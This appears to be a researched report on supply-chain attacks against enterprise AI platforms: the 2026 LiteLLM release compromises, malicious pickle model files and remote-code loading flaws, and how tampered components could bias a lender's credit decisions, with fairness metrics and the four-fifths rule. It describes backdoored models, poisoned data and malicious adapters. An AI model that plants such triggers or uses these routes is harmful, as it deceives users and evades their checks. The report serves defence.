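# Compromised third-party components in enterprise AI platforms: exposed customer data, biased credit decisions and due diligence

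## The outside parts of an AI platform, and the example of a lender

An enterprise AI platform is the software a company uses to apply AI models to its own business, for example to read documents, answer customers or score loan applications. Very few companies write all of it themselves. A *third-party component* is a library, model, dataset, adapter or hosted service that a company uses in its platform but did not make. The makers and distributors of these components are *upstream* of the company, meaning earlier in the supply chain. An attacker who tampers with a component upstream can reach every company that uses it.

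The attacker may want to steal customer data or change the platform's output, for instance by lowering the credit scores of one group. Investigators have documented thefts through tampered components, but the evidence on deliberately biased decisions comes mainly from experiments.

### Six kinds of component

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) groups the suppliers of an AI system into data, models, programs and infrastructure. Within each group, it separates those who create a component from those who host it and those who use it. The creator and host are often different organisations, and tampering at either one reaches the user.

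A **software library** is code that other people wrote and that a company's program calls. Developers ranging from large firms to single volunteers publish libraries on package registries, which are public services such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). An installer program downloads the library and every other library it depends on. Unless the company has specified a version, the next installation usually downloads the newest one. The library runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so it can usually read that program's files, memory and passwords, and change any value the program handles.

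A **gateway library** passes an application's requests to one or more AI models and holds the keys (secret access codes) for them. Companies use one so they can switch models without rewriting their own code. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, translates each request into the chosen provider's format and returns every answer in the same format. The documentation of agentgateway, a similar product, lists prompt logging, changes to request fields, and filters on both requests and responses. Because a gateway normally reads and rewrites traffic, an attacker who controls one can do the same without further access. If the company has connected an outside logging service, LiteLLM also sends messages and responses there unless someone turns this off.

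Companies can run LiteLLM on their own servers, which, as LiteLLM points out, keeps prompts, responses and provider keys inside their own infrastructure. That removes one outside party from the path of the data, but it does not help when the malicious code is inside the gateway. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 an attacker used LiteLLM's own release pipeline to publish a version containing credential-stealing malware.

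A **downloaded model** is a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs, usually accompanied by configuration files. AI companies, universities and private individuals upload models to hubs such as Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million. A copy on the company's own servers stays the same until someone replaces it, but a program that fetches the model by name at each start may get a different version if the hub's copy has changed. The model receives every document the company gives it and determines the answer. Weights alone cannot open other files or send data anywhere, but some file formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the model.

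Few developers seem to check what they download. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one open-source project, and more than 5,000 repositories that named at least one. Another 419 models were fine-tuned derivatives, made by training a flagged model further. The recurring code patterns they extracted from 1,156 Python files included no check of a model's origin. The counts do not show how many of the models are malicious or how many businesses run them, because they are based on scanner flags and names in source files.

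An **adapter** is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model for a particular task. Training one takes far less computing power than training the model itself, so many more people can make and publish them, generally on the same hubs. Once the company loads an adapter on top of a base model, the adapter can alter any answer the model gives, so a clean test of the base model alone is no evidence about the combination. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists malicious adapters, poisoned training data and altered weights as ways to plant bias or hidden triggers in a model.

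A **dataset** comes from a data broker, a public body, a research group or the open web, as a single file or a regular feed. Sheh and Geappen add the aggregator, a role that other components lack. The aggregator defines a collection but does not necessarily store its contents, and the person hosting one item may not know that it belongs to a dataset. A dataset has no access to the company's systems, but it affects the models trained on it, and deleting the file later does not remove that effect.

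A **hosted model service** runs on the provider's computers, and the company sends it requests over the network. The provider can change the model without any action by the company. The provider can also read whatever the company sends and change whatever comes back, but the service cannot access the company's other records unless the company allows it to.

### Flaws and tampering, theft and alteration

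*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes two incidents that show the difference between a *vulnerability*, an unintended flaw in a component made in good faith, and a *compromise*, deliberate tampering with a component or the channel that delivers it. The vulnerability was in LangChain, a library for connecting language models to other software. Its mathematics feature passed text to a Python command that executes whatever it receives, so an attacker who could influence the text could run their own code. The compromise happened in late 2022, when an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, using the same name as a genuine part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The standard installer gave the false package priority, and the package collected user names, environment variables (settings that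 often include passwords) and files from the user's home directory.

The usual advice for a vulnerability is to update quickly. With a compromise the update may be the attack.

A vulnerability at a component's maker can also lead to a compromise that reaches its users. Attackers used Ultralytics, an AI package, to spread hidden cryptocurrency miners. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces the attack to a template injection flaw, which the attackers exploited to publish malicious packages.

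The literature does not always separate compromised components from vulnerable ones. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) puts compromised models and vulnerable frameworks in one list. Some of the models flagged as "vulnerable" in the Hugging Face study have deliberate backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger), so a count of "vulnerable" components should not be read as a count of attacks.

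Detecting theft also takes different evidence from detecting alteration. Stolen data has to leave the company, and network records may show this. An altered output travels through the normal channels, and the alteration may show up only as a pattern across many decisions. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers are shifting from goals such as intrusion towards manipulating what AI systems output. The real incidents they cite support this only weakly, because torchtriton stole data and the malicious models on Hugging Face ran code on the user's machine. For altered outputs, they rely largely on academic demonstrations.

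### One application, step by step

The lender in this example and all its figures are invented. The lender receives 1,000 loan applications a day, 800 from people in group A and 200 from people in group B. On a normal day it approves 60% of each group, or 480 people from A and 120 from B. Its platform has a gateway library, a downloaded language model that reads application documents, the lender's own scoring model (trained partly on purchased data), and a hosted model service that drafts letters.

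1. The applicant uploads a form, payslips and bank statements. The lender's own code hands the text to the gateway library. A tampered gateway could copy the documents to an attacker, or change a figure in them before any model receives it.
2. The gateway forwards the text to the downloaded language model, which runs on the lender's servers and returns a short record of income, rent, debts and length of employment. A tampered model could return an income of 2,600 a month where the payslip has 3,100. An adapter, if the lender used one, would act at this point too.
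3. The scoring model turns the record into a score, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender trained it on its own past loans and on loan records from a data supplier. If someone falsified the bought records, the tampering happened before this application arrived, perhaps months before, and its effect is already in the weights.
4. The lender's code compares the score with a cut-off and stores an approval or a refusal. No outside model takes part, but any software library in the same program could change the score or the cut-off in memory.
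5. The gateway sends the decision and the main reasons for it to the hosted model service, which returns a letter to the applicant. Someone with control of that service could keep the applicant's details or put false reasons in the letter. The stored decision would stand.

Tampering at the first two steps does not change the scoring model. A lender that tested only that model, on clean records, would find nothing wrong even as it refused more applicants from group B.

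### Three measures of unequal treatment

The lender can notice such a rise only if it has a number to watch. Suppose 70% of the applicants in each group would repay a loan, which is 560 people in A and 140 in B. On a normal day the lender approves 80% of those who would repay, or 448 people from A and 112 from B, and its remaining approvals go to people who would not repay. Now suppose tampering cuts approvals in group B from 120 to 90, while approvals in group A stay the same. Of those 90 people in B, 84 would repay.

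In the formulas below, P(approved | B) is the share of group B's applicants whom the lender approves. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the same measures for jobs instead of loans, and calls the first the statistical parity difference and the second the disparate impact ratio.

**Demographic parity difference** = P(approved | B) − P(approved | A)

This is the gap in approval rates. Zero means equal rates, and a negative figure means group B is approved less often. On the tampered day the gap is 90/200 − 480/800 = 45% − 60% = −15 percentage points.

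**Adverse impact ratio** = P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A)

The denominator is the approval rate of the most favoured group, here A. The ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 on the tampered day, compared with 1 on a normal day.

**Equal opportunity difference** = P(approved | B, would repay) − P(approved | A, would repay)

This is the gap in approval rates among applicants who would repay. On the tampered day, it was 84/140 − 448/560 = 60% − 80% = −20 percentage points.

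The measures can give different results. If the tampered platform still approved 120 people from group B but picked them at random, the approval rates would match, so the demographic parity difference would be zero and the adverse impact ratio would be 1. But a random 60% of the 140 good borrowers in B is again 84 people, so the equal opportunity difference would still be −20 points. Each day, 28 people who would have repaid would lose their loans to applicants chosen at random, which the first two measures would not show.

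The equal opportunity difference is hard to measure in practice because a lender learns only slowly who repays, and never learns it directly for the people it refused. The lender can calculate approval rates on the same day it makes its decisions.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for concern is a ratio of 0.8, which comes from American employment practice. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and other federal agencies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. Under the text in the federal code (EEOC, 2024), agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

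The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) describes the four-fifths rule as a "rule of thumb" that is "not intended as a legal definition", a practical way to direct the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies. In its example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 45% of American Indian applicants and 48% of Hispanic applicants. The American Indian rate is 75% of the white rate, so the rule indicates adverse impact for that group. It does not for Hispanic applicants, because their rate is 80% of the white rate, which is not less than four-fifths.

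At the invented lender, an attacker who knew the threshold could have 24 more people in group B refused every day, cutting the group's approvals from 120 to 96, a rate of 48%, without breaching the rule. The guidelines partly cover this case, since smaller differences may still count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 applications, the gap between 60% and 48% is about three standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce in a day. Under the 1979 answers, the agencies may also look beyond the 80% figure when the number of selections is large.

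Small numbers cause the opposite problem. If the lender had only ten applicants a day from group B and treated them fairly, approvals would still fall to four or fewer by chance on about one day in six, putting the ratio below 0.8. The guidelines allow for this too, and suggest looking at evidence over a longer period.

Writers on credit often borrow the four-fifths rule and sometimes mistake its source. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) attributes it to US fair lending law. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) correctly traces it to the employment guidelines, and *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) connects the ratio with employment cases. As the title of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) states, the rule also differs from disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which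 a plaintiff challenges a specific policy for its disproportionate effect on a protected group.

The rule may soon lose its official standing even in employment. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive portions, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The agency's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. A lender can keep using a ratio of 0.8 as an internal warning threshold either way, since the guidelines never governed lending.

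## How a malicious release of a software library reaches an AI platform

The invented lender's installer fetches new versions of the gateway library from a registry, usually without anyone at the lender reading the code. An attacker can therefore run code on the lender's servers without breaking into them, by publishing one malicious version under the library's real name. Attackers did this to LiteLLM in March and October 2026, and obtained the right to publish in a different way each time.

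### The right to publish

PyPI accepts a new version of a package from anyone who can prove they have the right to publish it. The traditional proof is a publishing token, which works like a password for uploads. Anyone who has the token can upload from any computer, and PyPI cannot distinguish a thief's upload from a maintainer's.

Larger projects usually publish releases through a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that takes the source code from the project's repository (its shared store of code, often on GitHub), tests it, packs it into an installable file and uploads the result. The upload needs a credential, and many projects keep a token for it in the pipeline's settings, where other steps can often read it. Those steps run third-party components, such as testing tools and security scanners, and a component that has been tampered with can steal the token.

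Trusted publishing eliminates the stored token. The project tells PyPI in advance which workflow (the file that lists the pipeline's steps) in which repository may publish. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity to PyPI, and PyPI issues a credential that expires within minutes. Anyone who can change the workflow and start it can still publish a malicious package, including an attacker who has taken over the account of a developer with those permissions. Mozilla.ai, which makes a rival gateway called any-llm, uses trusted publishing. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on its blog, goes too far in concluding that this prevents a compromised developer account from publishing a malicious package.

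An outsider can sometimes publish a malicious release without taking over anyone's account. The Ultralytics attackers did this in December 2024 by exploiting a template injection flaw, which arises when a workflow pastes text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change, into a command. The text then runs as part of the command with the workflow's access, which may include permission to publish.

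### How users come to install it

While a malicious release is on the registry, everybody who installs the library without specifying a version receives it. Often nobody starts the installation by hand, because many companies rebuild their applications automatically, and a rebuild may begin by reinstalling every library.

A company may use the library without knowing it, as an indirect dependency. Suppose the lender installs a framework for building AI agents that requires LiteLLM but does not fix a version. The installer then fetches the newest LiteLLM along with the framework. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), published after the March attack, warned of this route through agent frameworks, orchestration tools and MCP servers (programs that connect models to outside tools and data).

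Many companies install a container image instead, a program packaged with all the libraries it needs. They fetch the image by its tag, a label such as a version number or "latest". LiteLLM reported that people who ran its official image in March were safe because the image's build fixed the exact versions of its dependencies. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in October the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all led to a malicious image for about two and a half hours, so even companies that requested the stable version during that time received the malicious one.

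### When the code runs

Malicious code in a library has no effect until it runs. Some packages run a set-up script during installation, but library code usually runs on import, when a program loads the library. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign in which attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the malicious PyPI releases was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for the AI company Mistral's models, and its malware ran on import. LiteLLM (2026) told its users that its gateway did not put them at risk, because it calls Mistral's service directly over the network and never loads the mistralai package.

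Malicious code in a Python start-up file can run even if no program loads the compromised library. Each time Python starts, it reads every file whose name ends in .pth in the folder that holds its installed libraries. These files mainly tell Python where to look for more code, but as StepSecurity explains, Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". The first malicious LiteLLM release of March, 1.82.7, ran its hidden code only when a program loaded the gateway's proxy module, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Version 1.82.8, released soon after, added a .pth file that ran the hidden code whenever Python started on a system with that version installed.

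The October release worked the same way. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) describes two files that Python looks for when it starts, a .pth file and sitecustomize.py. Engineers who started Python or its standard installer, pip, to check for the malicious version triggered the malware again. LiteLLM advised deleting the malicious files from the command line before running pip, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

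The lender's scoring model might share a Python environment with the gateway. The malware would then start whenever the scoring model started, even if no application passed through the gateway.

### March 2026: a tampered security scanner

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, is an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it in their build pipelines. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used aqua-bot, an automated account belonging to the Trivy project, to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the attackers put it on GitHub and on Docker registries, which distribute container images. They also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the ready-made step that runs Trivy inside a GitHub pipeline. A version tag names one state of the code, but anyone with enough control of the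 repository can point it to a different one, so even a project that had deliberately stayed with an older tag could get the malicious code.

JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the Trivy download to one step of LiteLLM's pipeline, which fetched the newest version on every run without checking the file against a known checksum. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two further weaknesses: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to LiteLLM's container registries. The scanner could therefore read everything an attacker needed to publish malicious releases.

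On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM reported that the initial evidence pointed to a direct upload to PyPI that bypassed the pipeline. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* cites researchers at Endor Labs who found the malicious code in the PyPI packages but not in the project's GitHub repository, so a review of the public source code would not have revealed it.

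The package's file list did not reveal the tampering either. A Python package lists its files with a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The list helps to detect files changed after packaging, but here the attacker did the packaging, and StepSecurity found the malicious .pth file listed with a hash like any other file.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The malware's .pth file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, and so on until a user's machine ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

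The link between Trivy and LiteLLM is a well-supported inference. TeamPCP had attacked Trivy five days earlier, Endor Labs matched the infrastructure and methods of the LiteLLM attack to the same group, and LiteLLM's pipeline was vulnerable to this kind of credential theft. Dholakia and Jaff present the link as their understanding at the time, and StepSecurity called it possible. The exact path of the credentials is less clear. BoostSecurity credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting the pipeline to Trivy, and he also pointed to the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive as the pivot of the attack.

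### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM published a root-cause analysis on 23 October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives its timeline in UTC.

1. On 27 May a LiteLLM developer added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the change and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.
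2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The platform stored a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. That token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full rights over every repository.
3. That night, shortly after ten o'clock, the attacker added workflows to temporary branches (side copies of the code) of two internal repositories. The workflows sent the GitHub tokens of two engineers to an address that the attacker controlled. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes.
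4. On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08, the attacker overrode branch protection, the setting that blocks unreviewed changes, and altered the release pipeline. It now took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm.
5. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 and the container registries at 11:46. By 11:54 the attacker had deleted the records of the release runs as well.

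Only revoking a leaked key makes copies of it useless. As the first step shows, people often misunderstand this and overwrite the change that exposed the key. That removes the change from the repository's visible history, but copies may already exist, and GitHub can keep the old version reachable for anyone who knows its identifier.

Early news reports give a different origin for the tokens. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both repeated LiteLLM's theory of 21 October that the coding tool Claude Code had left the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway open to the internet, and that the attacker had found them there. LiteLLM (2026) has since said that some of the beliefs in its first post were inaccurate or incomplete, and that the analysis of 23 October is the authoritative account.

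The security firm Wiz, cited in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), put downloads of the malicious version, 1.107.0, from PyPI at about 49,000. The security firm Socket estimates that LiteLLM is normally downloaded some 23 million times a week. At that average rate, PyPI would serve about 237,000 copies of all versions in the hour and three-quarters that the malicious one was available, so roughly a fifth of downloads went to a version released that day. This estimate is crude, because traffic varies over the day and some of the 49,000 downloads must have come from security researchers and automatic copying services, but it suggests how many installations take the newest version immediately.

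### What a signature proves

LiteLLM acknowledged in its review of the October attack that its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. It had introduced signatures after March to help users recognise genuine releases.

To sign a file, a program calculates the file's hash and processes it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer could use the private key. It does not show that the file contains the code its developers wrote, that anyone with authority wanted it released, or that the program is harmless.

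After March, LiteLLM began signing its container images and gave users a command to check the signatures. It recommended fetching the public key from one fixed commit, a recorded state of the code whose identifier depends on its contents, so that nobody could substitute another key at the same address. Dholakia and Jaff had hoped that signing would protect users from an attacker who publishes with stolen registry credentials or replaces an image after its release. Signing helps here only if the signing key is kept in a different environment from the upload token. A thief who has only the token then cannot produce the signature, so an upload from outside the pipeline, like the one in March, fails the check.

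In October the attacker controlled the pipeline, which signed whatever it built, so the malicious image had a genuine signature. According to LiteLLM, the image would have passed if a user had checked it with the recommended command.

Most of this account comes from LiteLLM, and the attacker deleted some of the logs. One piece of evidence from outside the company's account is the container image's build records, which list the source as Berri-AI/litellm, with the extra hyphen, according to Help Net Security. That would be expected if the official release workflow ran with an altered source, and it is hard to reconcile with an upload from another computer.

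The same record shows that a different check could have caught the October image. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of where, when and from which source someone built a component. A program that compared the source recorded there with the exact name of the real repository would have rejected the image, though a person reading the attestation might well have missed the hyphen.

The attacker could probably have got past even that check by putting the malicious code into the genuine repository, since they had owner rights and had already overridden branch protection. The build record would then have named the right source, but the change would have been visible in public code. IT-Administrator notes that the official source of version 1.107.0 on GitHub stayed clean. Comparing the package with its public source would have exposed the October attack, and the same check would have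 exposed the one in March. After March, LiteLLM made this comparison for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6.

### Why the reforms after March did not prevent October

After the first attack, LiteLLM paused releases, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, deleted about 6,000 old branches and began using a new pipeline on 30 March. The table lists the main reforms described by Dholakia and Jaff and by IT-Administrator alongside the events of October.

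| Reform after March | Attack it guards against | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| New keys and maintainer credentials | Reuse of the credentials stolen in March | The attacker used a key that leaked in May |
| Fixed versions of pipeline tools | A tampered tool such as Trivy | The attacker needed no tampered tool |
| Separate environments for tests, scans and publishing | A scanner that reads publishing credentials | The attacker altered the release process itself |
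| Trusted publishing | Theft of a long-lived PyPI token | The release came through the official pipeline |
| Signed images and version tags that nobody can move | Replacement of an existing image | The pipeline signed a new image under a new version number |
| Approval from an account tied to one office laptop | Misuse of a stolen engineer's account | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

Most of these measures would have made the March attack much harder, but they protected the path from the repository to the registry. The October attacker started with ownership of the GitHub organisation, which controls that path. According to the later timeline, the owner's token was enough to override branch protection, redirect the pipeline and run the workflows that collected two more engineers' tokens. LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had to defeat multiple independent security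 controls, but the timeline does not support describing those controls as independent. Requiring approval from two people gives little protection when one intruder can obtain both people's credentials from the same place.

The laptop rule was different because it required a physical device, which a stolen token could not replace. Normally an authorised engineer started a release and the account on the office laptop approved it. At the start of that week, LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve releases so that it could release bug fixes more often. According to The Hacker News, the attacker used this exception.

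It is unclear whether the old rule would have stopped the release. The attacker had the owner's token for eleven days and published only in the week when the rule changed. This timing is consistent with the rule having delayed the attacker, but it could also be coincidence. An organisation's owner can usually edit a repository's approval rules, so the attacker might have removed the requirement without touching the laptop. Doing so would have taken an extra step and perhaps left another trace.

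The causes that LiteLLM could most easily have removed were outside the release pipeline. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route completely. A narrower token would have limited the damage, because the agents only had to propose changes, and a token restricted to that task would not have let the attacker override branch protection. The Vanguard USA points out that the token also did not belong to a service account, which is an account set up for one program with only the rights that program needs. The dates may help to explain the oversight. LiteLLM opened an early version of its agents platform to the public on 8 May, less than six weeks after the new pipeline went into service, and the key leaked 19 days later. A review of the release process in March could not have covered the agents platform, which came later and had access to the whole organisation.

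LiteLLM has since said that it is revoking every token connected with its internal systems and outside suppliers, which addresses the actual cause. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and published the new key's fingerprint a week later so that users could verify it. In November, LiteLLM moved to keyless signing, in which the pipeline proves its identity to a certificate service and receives a key that lasts only minutes, so there is no stored key to steal. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October release, because the altered pipeline could have proved its identity too.

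LiteLLM has also given some attention to the pressure behind the relaxed rule. On 2 November it announced a change in how often it publishes releases and a trial of a long-term version for users who want fewer updates.

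## How a downloaded model file can run an attacker's code

The hypothetical lender could keep every software library it installs at a fixed version and still run an attacker's code, because it also downloads a language model. Many model files contain instructions as well as weights, and the program that loads such a file runs those instructions with its own permissions. Malicious instructions can therefore search for any passwords and customer records the program can access.

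### Saving and loading a model

In memory, a model is a set of linked Python objects: the weights, the layers that apply them to an input, and often some settings from training. To share the model, the developer converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, a process called serialization, and writes the bytes to a file. Loading the file rebuilds the objects.

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can store almost any kind of object because it records the steps for rebuilding it. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes a pickle file as a series of short instruction codes. The loader works through them in order, keeping values on a stack (a pile from which it always takes the top item), until it reaches a stop code. One of the codes, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments from the stack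 and calls the function. A legitimate file uses REDUCE to recreate parts of the model. Pickle does not restrict which function a file may name, so a malicious file can name one that runs a system command. The command runs during loading, before anyone has given the model an input, and the model may work normally afterwards.

PyTorch's standard way of saving a model is built on pickle. So is joblib, a common format for models made with scikit-learn, a statistics library that a lender might well use for credit scoring.

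The safetensors format, first released in September 2022, leaves out the instructions. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself in plain structured text and then the weights. The loader copies the weights into memory, and the file gives it no function to call. However, safetensors cannot store the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or the state of its training, so the loading program has to get the architecture from somewhere else.

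Other formats lie between these two. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats that five widely used machine-learning frameworks recommend. The table combines its findings with those of Casey and colleagues.

| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Any Python objects, as rebuilding steps | Yes |
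| PyTorch (pickle-based) | Weights, and optionally the whole model | Yes, unless the loader accepts only weights |
| Keras | Weights and a description of the layers, which may include Python code | Yes, unless "safe mode" blocks that code |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph limited to predefined operations | Unlikely |
| safetensors | Weights, with their names and sizes | No |

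PyTorch's weights_only setting turns on a restricted loader. The loader still reads pickle files, but it accepts only arrays of numbers and a few simple types, and it blocks imports of other code.

### Code and configuration beside the weights

A model on a hub is usually a folder, or repository, of several files. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, already contains the code for common architectures. A repository for a model with one of these architectures therefore needs only the weights and a configuration file, config.json, which specifies the model's architecture and size.

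A developer who invents a new kind of layer has to supply the code for it, normally as Python files in the model's repository. The Transformers library is supposed to run these files only if the user sets trust_remote_code to true. They then run like any other program on the user's computer. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the code is in a different file.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) searched the file lists and tags of every repository on five hubs for signs of custom loading code. It found them in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%), 3.20% of those on OpenCSG and 4.65% of those on ModelScope. On two small hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, every repository relied on custom loading code. Because the count was based on tags and file names, it may include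 some repositories whose models load without the extra code.

The share is below 2%, but the custom code is concentrated in text-generation models, the kind the lender wants. They accounted for 64.4% of the custom-code models on Hugging Face. New repositories of this kind peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, a month when Meta and Alibaba both released new model families.

Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions of the trust option. Many users assumed that it only allowed the library to read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with pinning and believed that choosing a fixed revision of a model also determined whether its code could run. Pinning fixes which version of the code is downloaded, but the trust option still controls whether that code runs.

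### How much of this is on the hubs

Casey and colleagues examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. They found 22,834 model files, of which 13,466 (59%) used formats they classed as unsafe and the rest used safetensors. They report a 2% margin of error, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they selected repositories by popularity.

The 59% figure also depends on a broad definition of "unsafe" that includes ONNX and the array format of NumPy, a library for numerical work. When the researchers tested ONNX, the planted code ran only after they extracted it from the file's metadata and executed it themselves. Without ONNX and NumPy files, the share falls to about 40%, nearly all of it pickle-based. These figures are more than two years old, and use of safetensors was already growing when the researchers collected them.

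A file in an unsafe format is usually harmless. Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment, recorded what each one did, and found 14 that were malicious, or about one in 900. Nine of these opened a connection that would have given an outsider control of the machine. The other five did things such as listing files or opening a web page, and looked like experiments. Digregorio and colleagues cite an earlier monitoring project that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months.

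Counts of flagged models are far higher. Digregorio and colleagues cite Hugging Face figures that, by April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. Most of the difference probably comes from files that could carry an attack but do not.

Nguyen and colleagues also used Protect AI's database to identify the flagged models they traced into public code. The database flags one of these, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, for a pickle-related threat. The classifier appears in 449 code repositories and 82 small public applications on Hugging Face. Developers have trained it further into 24 new models, only four of which have moved to safetensors.

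Users had downloaded the 419 derivatives of all the flagged models 22,963 times, and 43 of the derivatives were themselves flagged. Whether a derivative inherits a problem depends on where the problem is in the original. A malicious pickle instruction would run on the developer's computer but would not usually reach the derivative, because further training normally writes a new file. But custom code files and layers that contain code can be copied along with the model.

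Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether developers load flagged models in ways that would let the reported threat take effect, and found that they did in 553 of 554 relevant places in the code. In 272 of them, the developer used a function that the researchers describe as having no safeguard against unsafe pickle files, and in 261 the developer left an available safeguard unset or turned it off. The 261 figure somewhat overstates the present danger because it includes calls to PyTorch's loader that do not set weights_only, a restriction PyTorch has applied by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

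### When the loading library is at fault

A user who refuses custom code still relies on the library to enforce that refusal. In 2026, researchers reported several cases in which Hugging Face's libraries did not enforce it.

The most serious vulnerability was in the Transformers library. MITRE's official record, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), appeared on 24 May as CVE-2026-4372. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-4372*, the Croatian computer emergency team's copy of the record, an attacker could write the name of a second repository into an internal field of a model's config.json. When a user loaded the model in the ordinary way, the library accepted the field without filtering it, downloaded Python code from the second repository and ran it with all the user's permissions. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details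 CVE-2026-4372* adds that this bypassed the trust_remote_code setting and that the victim would see nothing unusual.

The flaw bypassed most of the precautions described so far. An attacker could exploit it even if the weights were in safetensors format, the trust option was off, and the repository the user had chosen contained no Python files. Pinning that repository would not have stopped the contents of the second one from changing.

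The official record lists every version before 5.3.0 as having the flaw, while *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) reports a narrower range from the security firm Pluto Security, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Either way, version 5.3.0 or later fixes it. The record describes the flaw as critical, although its severity score of 7.8 out of 10 falls in the band below, "high". Shodan lists an exploit-prediction score of 0.001, roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacks within 30 days, which gives no sign of widespread use.

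Users who updated to 5.3.0 still had a smaller problem. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from the emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a flaw in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. One function saved a Python file from the model's repository to the user's disk before checking whether the user had agreed to custom code. The library still prompted the user before running the file, so the flaw alone did not give an attacker control. INTERNET Watch's *「Hugging Face Transformers」に脆弱性、ユーザーの同意前にPythonファイルを保存* (2026) reports that no patch was available on 2 September, a day after the notice.

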